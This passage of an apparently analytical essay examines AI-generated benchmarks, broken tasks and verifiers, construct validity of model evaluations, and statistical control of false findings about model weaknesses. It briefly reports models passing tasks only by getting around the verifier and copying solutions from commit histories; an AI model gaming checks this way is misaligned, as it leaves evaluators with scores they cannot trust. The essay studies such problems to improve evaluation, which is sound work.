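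In materials science, a rank correlation would mean little because all ten models scored between 92.7% and 97.7% on the hand-made benchmark. Their scores on Opus 4.8's tasks ranged from 21.3% to 90.0%, and this wider spread is an improvement if the tasks are sound.

The evidence that the generated tasks are sound is weak. Kim and colleagues report that these tasks were of higher quality than the hand-made ones, but the ratings come from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that wrote the generated tasks. The judges could read the data files but could not run code and did not see the answer keys, so they had little chance of noticing a wrong key. They rated how clearly each task defined a checkable answer, how useful it was to science, and how much planning and tool use it required. High ratings on the last criterion are not surprising, because the revision loop is designed to make tasks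 require more planning and interpretation.

The average rating also hides a decline in how clear and checkable the tasks' answers are. On this criterion, the hand-made materials-science tasks got 4.76 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for those by Opus 4.8 and 3.93 for those by Sol.

Some tasks may also test the wrong ability. One published clinical-imaging task comes with a chest X-ray and a file of measurements. The solver has to calculate how wide the heart is relative to the chest using only the measurements, so a model could do this without looking at the X-ray.

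### The penalty for the model that fails

Opus 4.8 came fourth of ten models on the hand-made computational-biology tasks but eighth on the tasks it wrote and revised until it failed them. Its exact rank on the second set is uncertain, because only four points separate sixth place from eighth. But its score fell by 39.7 points from the first set to the second, while the other nine models' scores fell by an average of 20.5.

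Comparing the two writers is more informative, because all the models took both generated tests at the same effort setting. The table gives each newer model's lead over the older one from the same company, averaged over the three fields:

| Lead | On tasks by Opus 4.8 | On tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 over Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.5 points | 6.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.3 points | 15.1 points |

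Kim and colleagues cite the leads of 19.5 and 15.1 points as evidence that progress in AI quickly makes a fixed benchmark easier. But both figures come from tasks that the older model had been failing during construction. The leads are much smaller on the other writer's tasks, so most of the apparent progress seems to come from how the loop selected tasks.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect with much older models. It took four hand-made sets of language questions and, separately for each of 18 models, removed the questions that were easy for that model. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on the questions selected against it, and none rose.

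Selecting against strong models also made the rankings unstable. On two of the sets, which have three possible answers per question, every model then scored between about 35% and 45%. This is close to guessing, so a few questions could change the order. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the remaining questions. The ones they disagreed on may have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

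Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring the questions' difficulty with the same model that was used to select them. They also suggest selecting questions against several different models. This would spread the penalty across those models, but the test would still contain too many disputed questions.

Selecting failed tasks also magnifies the gaps between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the programming benchmark, includes a Hard set of 51 tasks chosen from models' failures and then audited by experts. Astra solved 46 of them and Gemini 30, but the two tied on the other 591 tasks, so Astra leads by 31 percentage points on the Hard set and only 2.5 on the whole benchmark. A Hard set can help separate strong models, but the size of the gap on it is a poor guide to the gap on ordinary programming tasks.

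### Is the task hard or broken?

Models fail broken tasks as well as hard ones, so an agent that revises tasks until a model fails them will collect both. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 task versions, and 50 have a wrong answer key that makes every model fail. If the tested model fails 10% of the 950 sound versions, the agent keeps 95 hard tasks and 50 broken ones, so about 34% of the tasks it keeps are broken.

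The share of broken tasks rises as models improve. If a stronger model failed only 2% of the sound versions, the loop would find 19 hard tasks and the same 50 broken ones, so 72% of its tasks would be broken. A judge that caught 80% of the broken tasks would lower the share to about 10% for the weaker model and 34% for the stronger one.

The judge in AutoSciBench may not catch many flawed tasks, because it is the same model that wrote the answer key and it sees the key while judging. The judge is also told that different answers don't prove a task is ambiguous, since the solver may have taken a shortcut. This is true, but it makes it easier for the judge to dismiss a correct answer that contradicts the key.

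An author can also make models fail by leaving out necessary information. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes authors who start with a prompt that works and remove words until it fails. For example, "What date is ten working days after 20 December 2024 in England?" has one answer. Without "in England", the solver has to guess which public holidays count. The question is then harder to answer correctly but requires no more skill with dates.

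Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, measured how often low scores have causes like these. They examined 639 tasks that contributors had submitted for a new version of Terminal-Bench. No model had solved 125 of them without cheating. The researchers sorted these 125 tasks as follows:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution worked, and they found no other disqualifying fault | 78 |
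| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half of the failed attempts | 8 |
| A model could pass only by getting around the verifier | 4 |
| There was too little evidence that anyone could solve the task | 21 |

More than a third of the unsolved tasks were therefore poor evidence of a limit in the models' abilities. On one task with a pass rate of 0%, all 18 attempts ended in a technical failure before the model had done any real work. On another with the same pass rate, models failed 33 times although the reference solution worked, and they typically wrote a great deal before failing.

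Even the 78 tasks in the first row may have undetected problems. For 53 of them, the reference solution had run only once, and a working solution doesn't prove that the verifier would accept other correct solutions.

### Which checks can tell the difference?

No single check is enough, because a task can be broken in several ways:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution through the verifier | Impossible requirements, or a verifier that rejects the intended answer | A mistake that is in both the solution and the answer key |
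| Submit an empty answer | A verifier that passes everything | A verifier that accepts more convincing wrong answers |
| Tell a model to pass by any means | Ways around the verifier | Tricks that the model doesn't think of |
| Read the records of failed attempts | Crashes, missing files and time limits | A plausible but wrong answer key |
| Have someone else solve the task independently | Wrong keys and missing information | Faults in tasks that the solver can't do |

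A reference solution is least useful when the same agent wrote both the solution and the answer key. Suppose the task is to find the date 45 days after 20 January 2024. An agent that counts only 28 days in February will put 6 March in the key instead of 5 March, then write a solution that also outputs 6 March and gets full marks.

An independent success is better evidence that a task is solvable. Each of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* was solved by at least one leading model, so it is very likely that all of them are solvable. But a benchmark with this requirement can't include tasks that no current model can solve. The repairs to that benchmark also show how much a verifier can affect results. The old verifier couldn't run its hidden tests properly if a model had edited one of the same files. This caused a total of 44 failed runs for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 before the repair, and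 none after it.

Evaluators can also measure difficulty without relying on failures. For each task that a model had solved at least once, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recorded the smallest amount of output in a successful attempt. When they compared a task known from other evidence to be hard with an easier one, the hard task needed more output about 75% of the time. The measure is far from perfect, but it uses only solved tasks, and a task that a model has solved without cheating is much less likely to be broken.

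### AutoBenchmark's five judges

AutoBenchmark, the system that Li and colleagues at Meta describe in *Aligning Autoresearch*, builds several of these checks into the loop. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 writes ten tasks, which have to pass the reference-solution check with a score of at least 0.9. Muse Spark and the weaker Muse Glimmer then attempt each task once. Five judges review the benchmark, each with a different question:

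- Construct validity: does it measure the ability it is supposed to measure?
- Correctness: are the materials, answer keys and scoring right, with no leaked answers?
- Feasibility: could a stronger model solve the tasks with the material provided?
- Usefulness: would doing better on it help with real scientific work?
- Overall quality: does it have any serious flaw when taken as a whole?

The agent goes through this process ten times, normally starting each revision from the lowest-scoring version that has passed all five judges. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4 out of 100, but failed on feasibility, so the agent went back to the third version. The eighth version passed all five judges with a score of 43.5.

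The judges can also find faults that raise scores or leave them unchanged. In one benchmark, files that were supposed to be neutral evidence gave away the answers, so the models did very well. In another, a file that the agent described as a textbook chapter was actually a university home page, an error that no pattern of scores would reveal.

Another judge checks whether each revision would make sense to an author who hadn't seen any model's answers, and rejects any change justified only by how the models responded. AutoSciBench does almost the opposite, using the model's attempts to work out which shortcuts to close.

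To check whether tasks are hard only for Muse Spark, Li and colleagues also use outside models whose results the agent never sees. Nvidia's Nemotron attempts every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempts only the best one. On the benchmark about rebuttals in peer review, detailed human direction lowered Muse Spark's score from 84.4 to 43.5 and Nemotron's from 81 to 39.1, so the extra difficulty wasn't specific to Muse Spark. But outside models can't rule out broken tasks, since they would fail those too.

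The main weakness of these checks is that Muse Spark does nearly all of them. It writes the tasks, attempts them, marks the answers and acts as all five judges. If it gets a subject wrong, the judges will probably make the same mistake.

### How much human direction helps

Li and colleagues compared four levels of human involvement:

1. The agent works without any direction.
2. A person states in one sentence what the benchmark should test.
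3. A person writes a detailed specification and selects the source material.
4. A person does the same and also gives advice between revisions.

Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 at the first level and 65.9 on the rebuttal benchmark at the third. These scores are hard to compare because there was only one unaided run, and the agent chose a different subject for it. With ten tasks, the standard error of the 65.9 could be as large as 15 points.

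The test of advice during a run is cleaner. The agent was building a benchmark about bugs that quietly make AI training worse, and after five versions Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then continued the run twice, once with advice from a person and once without. The person told the agent to use jobs lasting several hours, supply complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by testing what the code did. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from the run with advice, compared with 88.1 without it. Nemotron scored 48.8 with the advice and 83.8 without it. There was only one run of each kind, but the advice seems to have helped a lot.

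The published example tasks suggest that people should also check the finished benchmarks. One benchmark is meant to test whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. According to its description, each task gives only a general research goal. But the example task includes the failed idea, the trial that refuted it, and a statement that a large trial should outweigh a plausible theory, so it mostly tests whether a model can read a trial report.

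In one example from the rebuttal benchmark, the solver must judge whether a neuroscience paper's authors resolved a reviewer's concerns. The reviewer wrote that their answers were satisfactory. In the answer key, however, two concerns are only partly resolved and one is not resolved at all, and the solver is told not to rely on the reviewer's verdict. The key may be right, since reviewers sometimes accept weak answers. But a solver could also lose marks just for disagreeing with Muse Spark. Li and colleagues could test this by asking neuroscientists to judge the same concerns without seeing the key.

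## What does agreement or disagreement with a hand-made benchmark show?

People check an agent's tests against hand-made benchmarks because the agent had no part in writing those benchmarks, so it can't have introduced the mistakes that it may repeat throughout its own tests. Outsiders have also had time to find faults in the well-known benchmarks, and results for dozens of models are available. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) surveyed 14,767 papers that introduce or update ways of evaluating models, and asked whether tests made with AI add independent evidence or reproduce the blind spots of the models involved. Comparing those tests with a hand-made benchmark is one way to answer that question.

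Two tests can agree for reasons that have little to do with the ability they are meant to measure, and when they disagree, the hand-made benchmark may be the flawed one.

### Agreement that comes from general capability

Models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Suppose a generated test of date arithmetic and a hand-made one each correlate at 0.9 with general capability and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This doesn't prove that the generated test measures date arithmetic, because a history quiz could correlate just as strongly with the hand-made test.

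Partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after removing the part that general capability predicts:

partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here r is the correlation between the two tests, and a and b are their correlations with general capability. If r is 0.81, the partial correlation is 0. If r is 0.90, it is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47, which means that models that do better on one test than their general capability predicts tend to do so on the other too.

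This calculation is imprecise when there are few models. For 15 models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.51 to 0.93, so an evaluator couldn't tell 0.81 from 0.90. Errors in the capability score can also inflate the partial correlation. If that score has a reliability of 0.8, each test's correlation with it drops from 0.9 to about 0.80, and the partial correlation is 0.46 even though the tests have nothing in common beyond capability.

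### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a more general approach to this problem, which goes back to Campbell and Fiske (1959). A test has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if it correlates less strongly with tests of different abilities. A generated date test that correlates at 0.85 with a hand-made date test and at 0.83 with a history quiz has convergent validity but little discriminant validity. A correlation of only 0.55 with the history quiz would be much better evidence that the generated test measures something specific to dates.

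*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which scores for distinct abilities such as reasoning and social intelligence should not correlate at all. Few tests of language models would meet it, because general capability affects many scores.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early application to language models. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which the paper treated as a test of alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The paper calls these figures high even for capability benchmarks, which correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. But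 a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark, so most benchmarks will correlate better with it than with each other. The 70.8% implies that a typical capability benchmark correlated with the combined score at about √0.708, or 0.84. By that standard, MT-Bench looks much like another capability benchmark, and Chatbot Arena somewhat less so.

In a larger comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was designed to measure, such as knowledge or refusal. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose answer format distorted the ranking, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

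Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, and that only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Agreement between a generated reasoning test and a hand-made one is therefore weak evidence that either measures reasoning in particular. But the choice of models may exaggerate this result. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest models will beat the smallest on almost any capability test. The study didn't remove the effect of general capability, so reasoning and knowledge might still be distinguishable among models of similar strength.

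Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed weakly, and some correlations for refusal and bias were near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as a sign that the benchmarks were poorly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several different things.

They also found benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what their names suggest, such as BBQ, a test of social bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

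Two tests can also agree because they share a format. In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). However, language models judged nearly all the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the two effects are hard to separate. The clearest evidence of a format effect is a single multiple-choice refusal benchmark, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. An evaluator can guard against this by including a reference benchmark in a different format from the generated test.

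### Do nine tests of persuasion agree?

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports the results of running nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. In one test, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for a donation, and in a third it argues for a false factual claim. The same language model played the listener in every test that needed one.

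One test was too unreliable for the main analysis. Across pairs of the other eight, the average Spearman correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.50. Noise can't explain such a low correlation, because the noise ceiling was at least 0.86 for every pair. Most of the agreement came from weak models that did badly on most tests. Among the five strongest models, the average correlation was 0.00.

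Dementaviciute and colleagues then removed the effect of general capability, which they measured with a knowledge test and an instruction-following test. This lowered the average correlation to 0.15, but individual pairs of tests changed much more:

| Pair of tests | Correlations with capability | Correlation with each other | After removing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective opinions and eating less meat | 0.90 and 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
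| False claims and eating less meat | −0.57 and 0.63 | −0.11 | 0.39 |

The first pair is a real case of the problem in the date example. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.63, or 0.57, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed. In the second pair, capability made the agreement look weaker than it was, because stronger models did worse at arguing for false claims.

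The stronger models did worse on that test largely because they declined to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of supporting it. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Counting only such attempts raised this test's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38. The 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since it may have argued only for the claims that were easiest to defend. Still, an automated evaluator that counts refusals as failures could report that a model lacks an ability it only declined to use.

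### Errors in hand-made benchmarks

A hand-made benchmark is a poor standard if many of its tasks are broken. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults, such as a wrong answer key or a missing requirement, in 25.7% of them. The flagged share was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety.

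These figures are rough. People reviewed 56 of the major faults the auditor reported, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. The true rate of major faults may be lower than reported, although the auditor also misses some. The 56 faults came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the review is limited evidence about whether the high rates in medicine and safety are accurate.

Removing the tasks with reported faults changed the models' rankings and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. Higher scores alone don't prove that those tasks were broken, because removing any set of hard tasks would also raise scores. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests that ask models to write database queries, in which correcting the questions and reference answers could also change the methods' rankings.

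SWE-bench Verified shows how a carefully screened benchmark can lose its value as a standard. Before abandoning it in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

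The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500 are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score about 84%. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists a top score of 93.9%, which requires passing at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks.

A model might pass some of these tasks by guessing the hidden requirement or by remembering the original fix. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a snippet of one task's description, the model reproduced the exact code change. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for at least some tasks.

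SWE-Bench Pro, the suggested replacement, had a similar problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. With that second score, an evaluator checking generated tests could see whether their agreement with the benchmark improves once the broken tasks are removed.

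Comparing only rankings can also hide contamination. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmark scores to build a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality. Excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the index's rate of decline by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the original rate of 0.73. A generated test could likewise closely match a contaminated benchmark's ranking while both misstated how far apart the models are.

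### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Before looking for faults, an evaluator should check whether noise or different settings could explain the disagreement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the software around the models, the test environments and the token limits. Running both tests with the same settings removes this problem. Four other causes need different checks:

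| Cause | Check | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty generated test | Experts solve its disputed tasks without seeing the answer key | They reject the key or the marks |
| Faulty or contaminated hand-made benchmark | Experts do the same for its disputed tasks, and models attempt newly written tasks of the same kind | The experts reject the key, or some models do much worse on the new tasks |
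| Saturation | Split the hand-made benchmark in half and compare the two rankings | The halves disagree with each other |
| Real difference in what the tests measure | Compare both tests with an outside measure, using only sound tasks | Each test is consistent, but they predict different outcomes |

Disputed tasks are those that contribute most to the disagreement, such as tasks that a model fails even though the other test ranks that model highly. The experts should receive tasks from both tests in random order, without knowing which test each came from. Otherwise they may look harder for mistakes in the generated tasks.

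Submissions whose correct score is known can expose a faulty verifier. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a hand-made benchmark in which the reference solution must score 1 and the unchanged project must score 0. For nearly half of the benchmark's 100 tasks, the verifier must also correctly classify other submissions, including alternative solutions, lazy ones and attempts to trick it.

Evaluators can also repair a suspect task and run it again. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks for training models. A language model judged that 74% of the tasks the base model never solved had tests that would reject correct work, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The researchers then added the missing requirements to some task descriptions. The base model solved each of these tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight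 attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. This is good evidence that the missing requirements caused many of the failures.

Patterns in models' answers can help find wrong answer keys in a hand-made benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) analyzes the responses of 114 models to seven benchmarks. Item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together, as *MathDuels* does, so it can identify questions on which the results don't fit the models' abilities, such as those with negative discrimination, which stronger models are more likely to get wrong. Of the 200 questions that Land's method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were faulty. The method can't detect a mistake that nearly all models share with the key.

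Saturation is easier to identify. Kim and colleagues, for example, compared AutoSciBench with a saturated hand-made materials-science benchmark. Adding weaker models to such a comparison could raise the agreement, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the strong models.

To see whether two benchmarks measure different abilities, Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers in two ways. One assumed that each model has a single ability covering both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They compared the methods using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Using separate abilities improved AUC by only 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks, but by 0.062 when a refusal benchmark was paired with one for over-refusal, which tests whether models reject harmless requests.

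An evaluator could compare a generated test with a hand-made one in the same way, but only after removing faulty tasks. If a verifier rejects one model's date format, for example, the results would also seem to depend on a separate ability.

An outside measure can show which differences between benchmarks matter in practice. METR (2026) had project maintainers review code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. If a generated test ranked models by how often maintainers accept their work, its ranking could reasonably differ from that of SWE-bench Verified even if neither test had errors.

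### Should a generated test agree with known rankings?

An evaluator that always reproduces known rankings adds only speed and lower cost. This can be enough for a developer who wants a quick check on every new version of a model. But an evaluation can rank models correctly and still lose other information. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Wei, 2026) compared ways to shorten multilingual benchmarks and found that the methods that best preserved rankings did not necessarily best preserve information about each model's weak points.

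The strongest case for requiring agreement is that an agent's surprising findings are probably mistakes much more often than discoveries. If the agent can't reproduce well-established results, people have little reason to believe its surprising ones. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 topics, and the usual ranking of models really changes on 20 of them. If it detects 80% of these changes and wrongly reports a change on 5% of the other topics, it will report 16 real changes and 49 false ones, so only a quarter of its findings will be right. If better marking lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, it would report about 10 false changes, and 62% of its findings would be right.

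Requiring generated evaluations to always agree with hand-made benchmarks would reject some of the most useful tests. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because a model can do well on refusal benchmarks by rejecting almost everything. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tend to have lower over-refusal scores. A rule that new safety tests must agree with refusal benchmarks would therefore have excluded the tests that exposed this problem. It would also favour generated tests that reproduce the faults in a hand-made benchmark. AutoBencher's novelty score goes to the other extreme by rewarding disagreement.

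An evaluator can avoid both extremes by requiring agreement only where the right result is well established:

1. Before the agent starts, people choose some familiar topics with sound hand-made tasks, and pairs of models whose order on those topics is clear. They should include a few specific strengths or weaknesses, such as a strong model that is known to be bad at dates. Otherwise almost any test of general capability would pass.
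2. The agent writes tasks on familiar and new topics together, using the same methods for answer keys and marking. It doesn't know which topics people will use for the check.
3. People compare the results on the familiar topics with a threshold that they set in advance, based on how well random samples of the hand-made tasks do.
4. If the test passes, people examine its new findings individually. If it fails, they audit the disputed tasks in both tests before deciding which one is wrong.

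Wang and colleagues checked their auditing agent in a similar way. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had already fixed 21 faults without seeing the agent's results, and the agent found 14 of them. People then reviewed 11 of its findings about tasks that the maintainers had not changed, and fully confirmed eight. The agent's success in finding known faults made its new findings more credible, but people still needed to review them, since three of the 11 were not fully confirmed.

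Success on familiar topics is also better evidence for some new topics than for others. An agent that uses a date library will probably produce a correct answer key for adding days to a date and for most other calendar calculations. But the library may not include a particular country's public holidays. If the agent fills those in from memory, its success at adding days is weak evidence that its answers about working days are correct.

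## Are the evaluator's written findings correct?

Automated evaluators often state their results as sentences. Automated Capability Discovery, for example, ends with a written report of what the model can and can't do. A finding such as "this model cannot plan under conflicting constraints" implies that the model's failures have a common cause and that the model could not have done better, but a list of failed tasks doesn't show either. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failure cases, which are individual examples, from failure modes, which are patterns that predict how a model will behave on new inputs. The finding about constraints describes a failure mode, so it needs evidence from new inputs.

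### What the claim about constraints needs

Suppose an agent finds that a model failed several travel-planning tasks in which the budget was too small. The model should have answered that no plan met every condition, but it returned plans that exceeded the budget.

To test the claim, the evaluator could generate 100 new trips with different cities, prices and budgets, and use code to find the cheapest plan for each. It should also word the requests in several ways. A 50% pass rate across five wordings could mean that the model passes about half the tasks with every wording, or that it passes 80% with three of them and 5% with the other two. In the second case, the problem is probably how the model interprets those two wordings.

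The evaluator also needs a contrast task that differs in one respect. If the cheapest plan costs €540, one version could have a budget of €500 and the other €560. Suppose that, across 100 such pairs, the model passes 90% of the possible trips and 50% of the impossible ones. If it passes only the possible version in 44 pairs and only the impossible version in 4, the gap is 40 points, plus or minus about 11, which is good evidence that the conflict causes the failures. If the model passed only 55% of the possible trips, it would be more accurate to say that it plans badly in general. The contrast also exposes a model that calls every trip impossible, which would get full marks on the impossible versions.

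*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a similar comparison to describe a weakness. It groups similar failures, then pairs the failures at the edge of each group with the most similar tasks that the model passed. A language model reads these pairs and describes what the failures have in common. Two similar tasks may differ in several ways, so pairs written to differ in only one way are stronger evidence.

The evaluator also needs to make a fair attempt to draw out an ability before writing that a model "cannot" do something. It could let the model reason for longer, use a calculator, or try several times. It could also tell the model that some trips may be impossible. If this hint raised the pass rate from 50% to 95%, the right finding would be that the model doesn't check whether a plan is possible unless prompted. Even a model that fails all 20 tasks in a small test could have a true success rate of up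 to 14%, using a 95% upper limit. Failing all 60 would lower that limit to 5%.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and a budget of thousands of dollars for each of two research questions, and the agents did poorly. To check whether the agent software was to blame, they repeated one study with a different model running in its developer's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

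### Why some weaknesses vanish on retesting

An evaluator that searches many topics will find apparent weaknesses even in a model that has none. Suppose it tries 200 topics with 20 tasks each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on every topic. These are the low scores that chance alone would produce:

| Correct answers out of 20 | Probability for one topic | Expected number among 200 topics |
|---|---|---|
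| 12 or fewer | 3.2% | 6.4 |
| 11 or fewer | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 10 or fewer | 0.26% | 0.5 |
| 8 or fewer | 0.01% | 0.02 |

Even if the model gets about 80% of tasks right on every topic, about two topics will score 55% or less by chance, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The evaluator might then report that the model is weak on railway timetables, for example, when it would get about 16 of 20 new timetable tasks right, as it would on any other topic.

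Reading the failed tasks may not reveal the mistake, because the model did fail nine of them, and a language model looking for a common cause can usually suggest one.

Selection also exaggerates real weaknesses. If the model's true accuracy on a topic is 70%, and the evaluator reports only topics with 11 or fewer correct answers, its reported scores for that topic will average about 52%.

### Separate tasks for discovery and confirmation

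The evaluator can avoid this error by searching for weaknesses with one set of tasks, the discovery set, and testing for them with another, the confirmation set. It forms a claim from the discovery set, then writes down the claim and the score that would support it before running the model on the confirmation set.

Even with new tasks, an evaluator that tests many claims will confirm some by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 200 tests and an overall rate of 5%, each topic is tested at 0.025%. With 20 tasks per topic, a topic meets this threshold only if the model gets 8 or fewer right. This excludes nearly all chance findings, but a topic where the model's true accuracy is 55% would meet the threshold only 13% of the time.

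Testing in two stages works much better. Suppose the evaluator follows up every topic with a score of 12 or lower. A topic with a true accuracy of 55% will be followed up about 75% of the time, along with six or seven topics that scored low by chance. The evaluator then runs 100 new tasks on each. If seven topics reach this stage, the correction has to cover only seven tests, and a score of 69 or lower out of 100 confirms a weakness. The truly weak topic will almost certainly score that low. With 700 tasks added to the original 4,000, the chance of finding it rises from 13% to about 75%.

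The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, Bonferroni limits the chance of any false finding, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of findings that are false, known as the false discovery rate. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no weakness. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

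p-value in position k ≤ (k / number of tests) × acceptable rate

Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the findings from lowest p-value to highest and gives each one a threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the acceptable rate. It accepts the last finding whose p-value is no higher than its threshold, and all those before it. Suppose seven tests give p-values of 0.0001, 0.004, 0.013, 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the acceptable rate is 5%. Bonferroni accepts the first two. Benjamini–Hochberg also accepts the third, because 0.013 is below 3/7 × 0.05, or about 0.021.

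These corrections work only if someone counts every test, including the ones that found nothing. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes software that updates the count whenever an agent tests a hypothesis, so the agent can't leave any out. The paper warns that no correction helps if the agent's code has already used the data meant for the final check. Testing on new tasks also can't reveal the error in an answer key that gets railway timetables wrong in the same way every time.

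### How often are such findings false?

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran experiments with language models and image generators in which one model searched for patterns in another model's behaviour. With existing methods that had no statistical safeguards, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

They then added a confirmation stage. Half of the queries went to finding patterns and half to testing them on new inputs. Their procedure turns each p-value into an e-value, which is large when the evidence for a pattern is strong:

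e-value = κ × p^(κ − 1)

The researchers choose κ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. Unlike p-values, e-values from successive batches of queries can simply be multiplied, so two such batches give 25. The procedure accepts the k strongest patterns if the weakest of them satisfies:

k × e-value ≥ maximum number of patterns / acceptable false discovery rate

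With at most 20 patterns and an acceptable rate of 10%, a single pattern would need an e-value of 200, but ten patterns would need only 20 each. The guarantee holds however the patterns are related, which is useful because an evaluator may report several overlapping weaknesses.

The confirmation stage reduced the false discovery rate to about the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Suppose an evaluator had reported 20 patterns, of which 6 were true. With confirmation, it would report about 4 true patterns and probably no false ones. This seems worthwhile for anyone who plans to act on the findings. Madras and colleagues also propose DISCO, a method that recovers some of the lost discoveries by basing the required e-value on the number of patterns actually tested instead of a maximum set in advance. If the evaluator tested only 8 patterns, a single pattern would need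 an e-value of 80 instead of 200.

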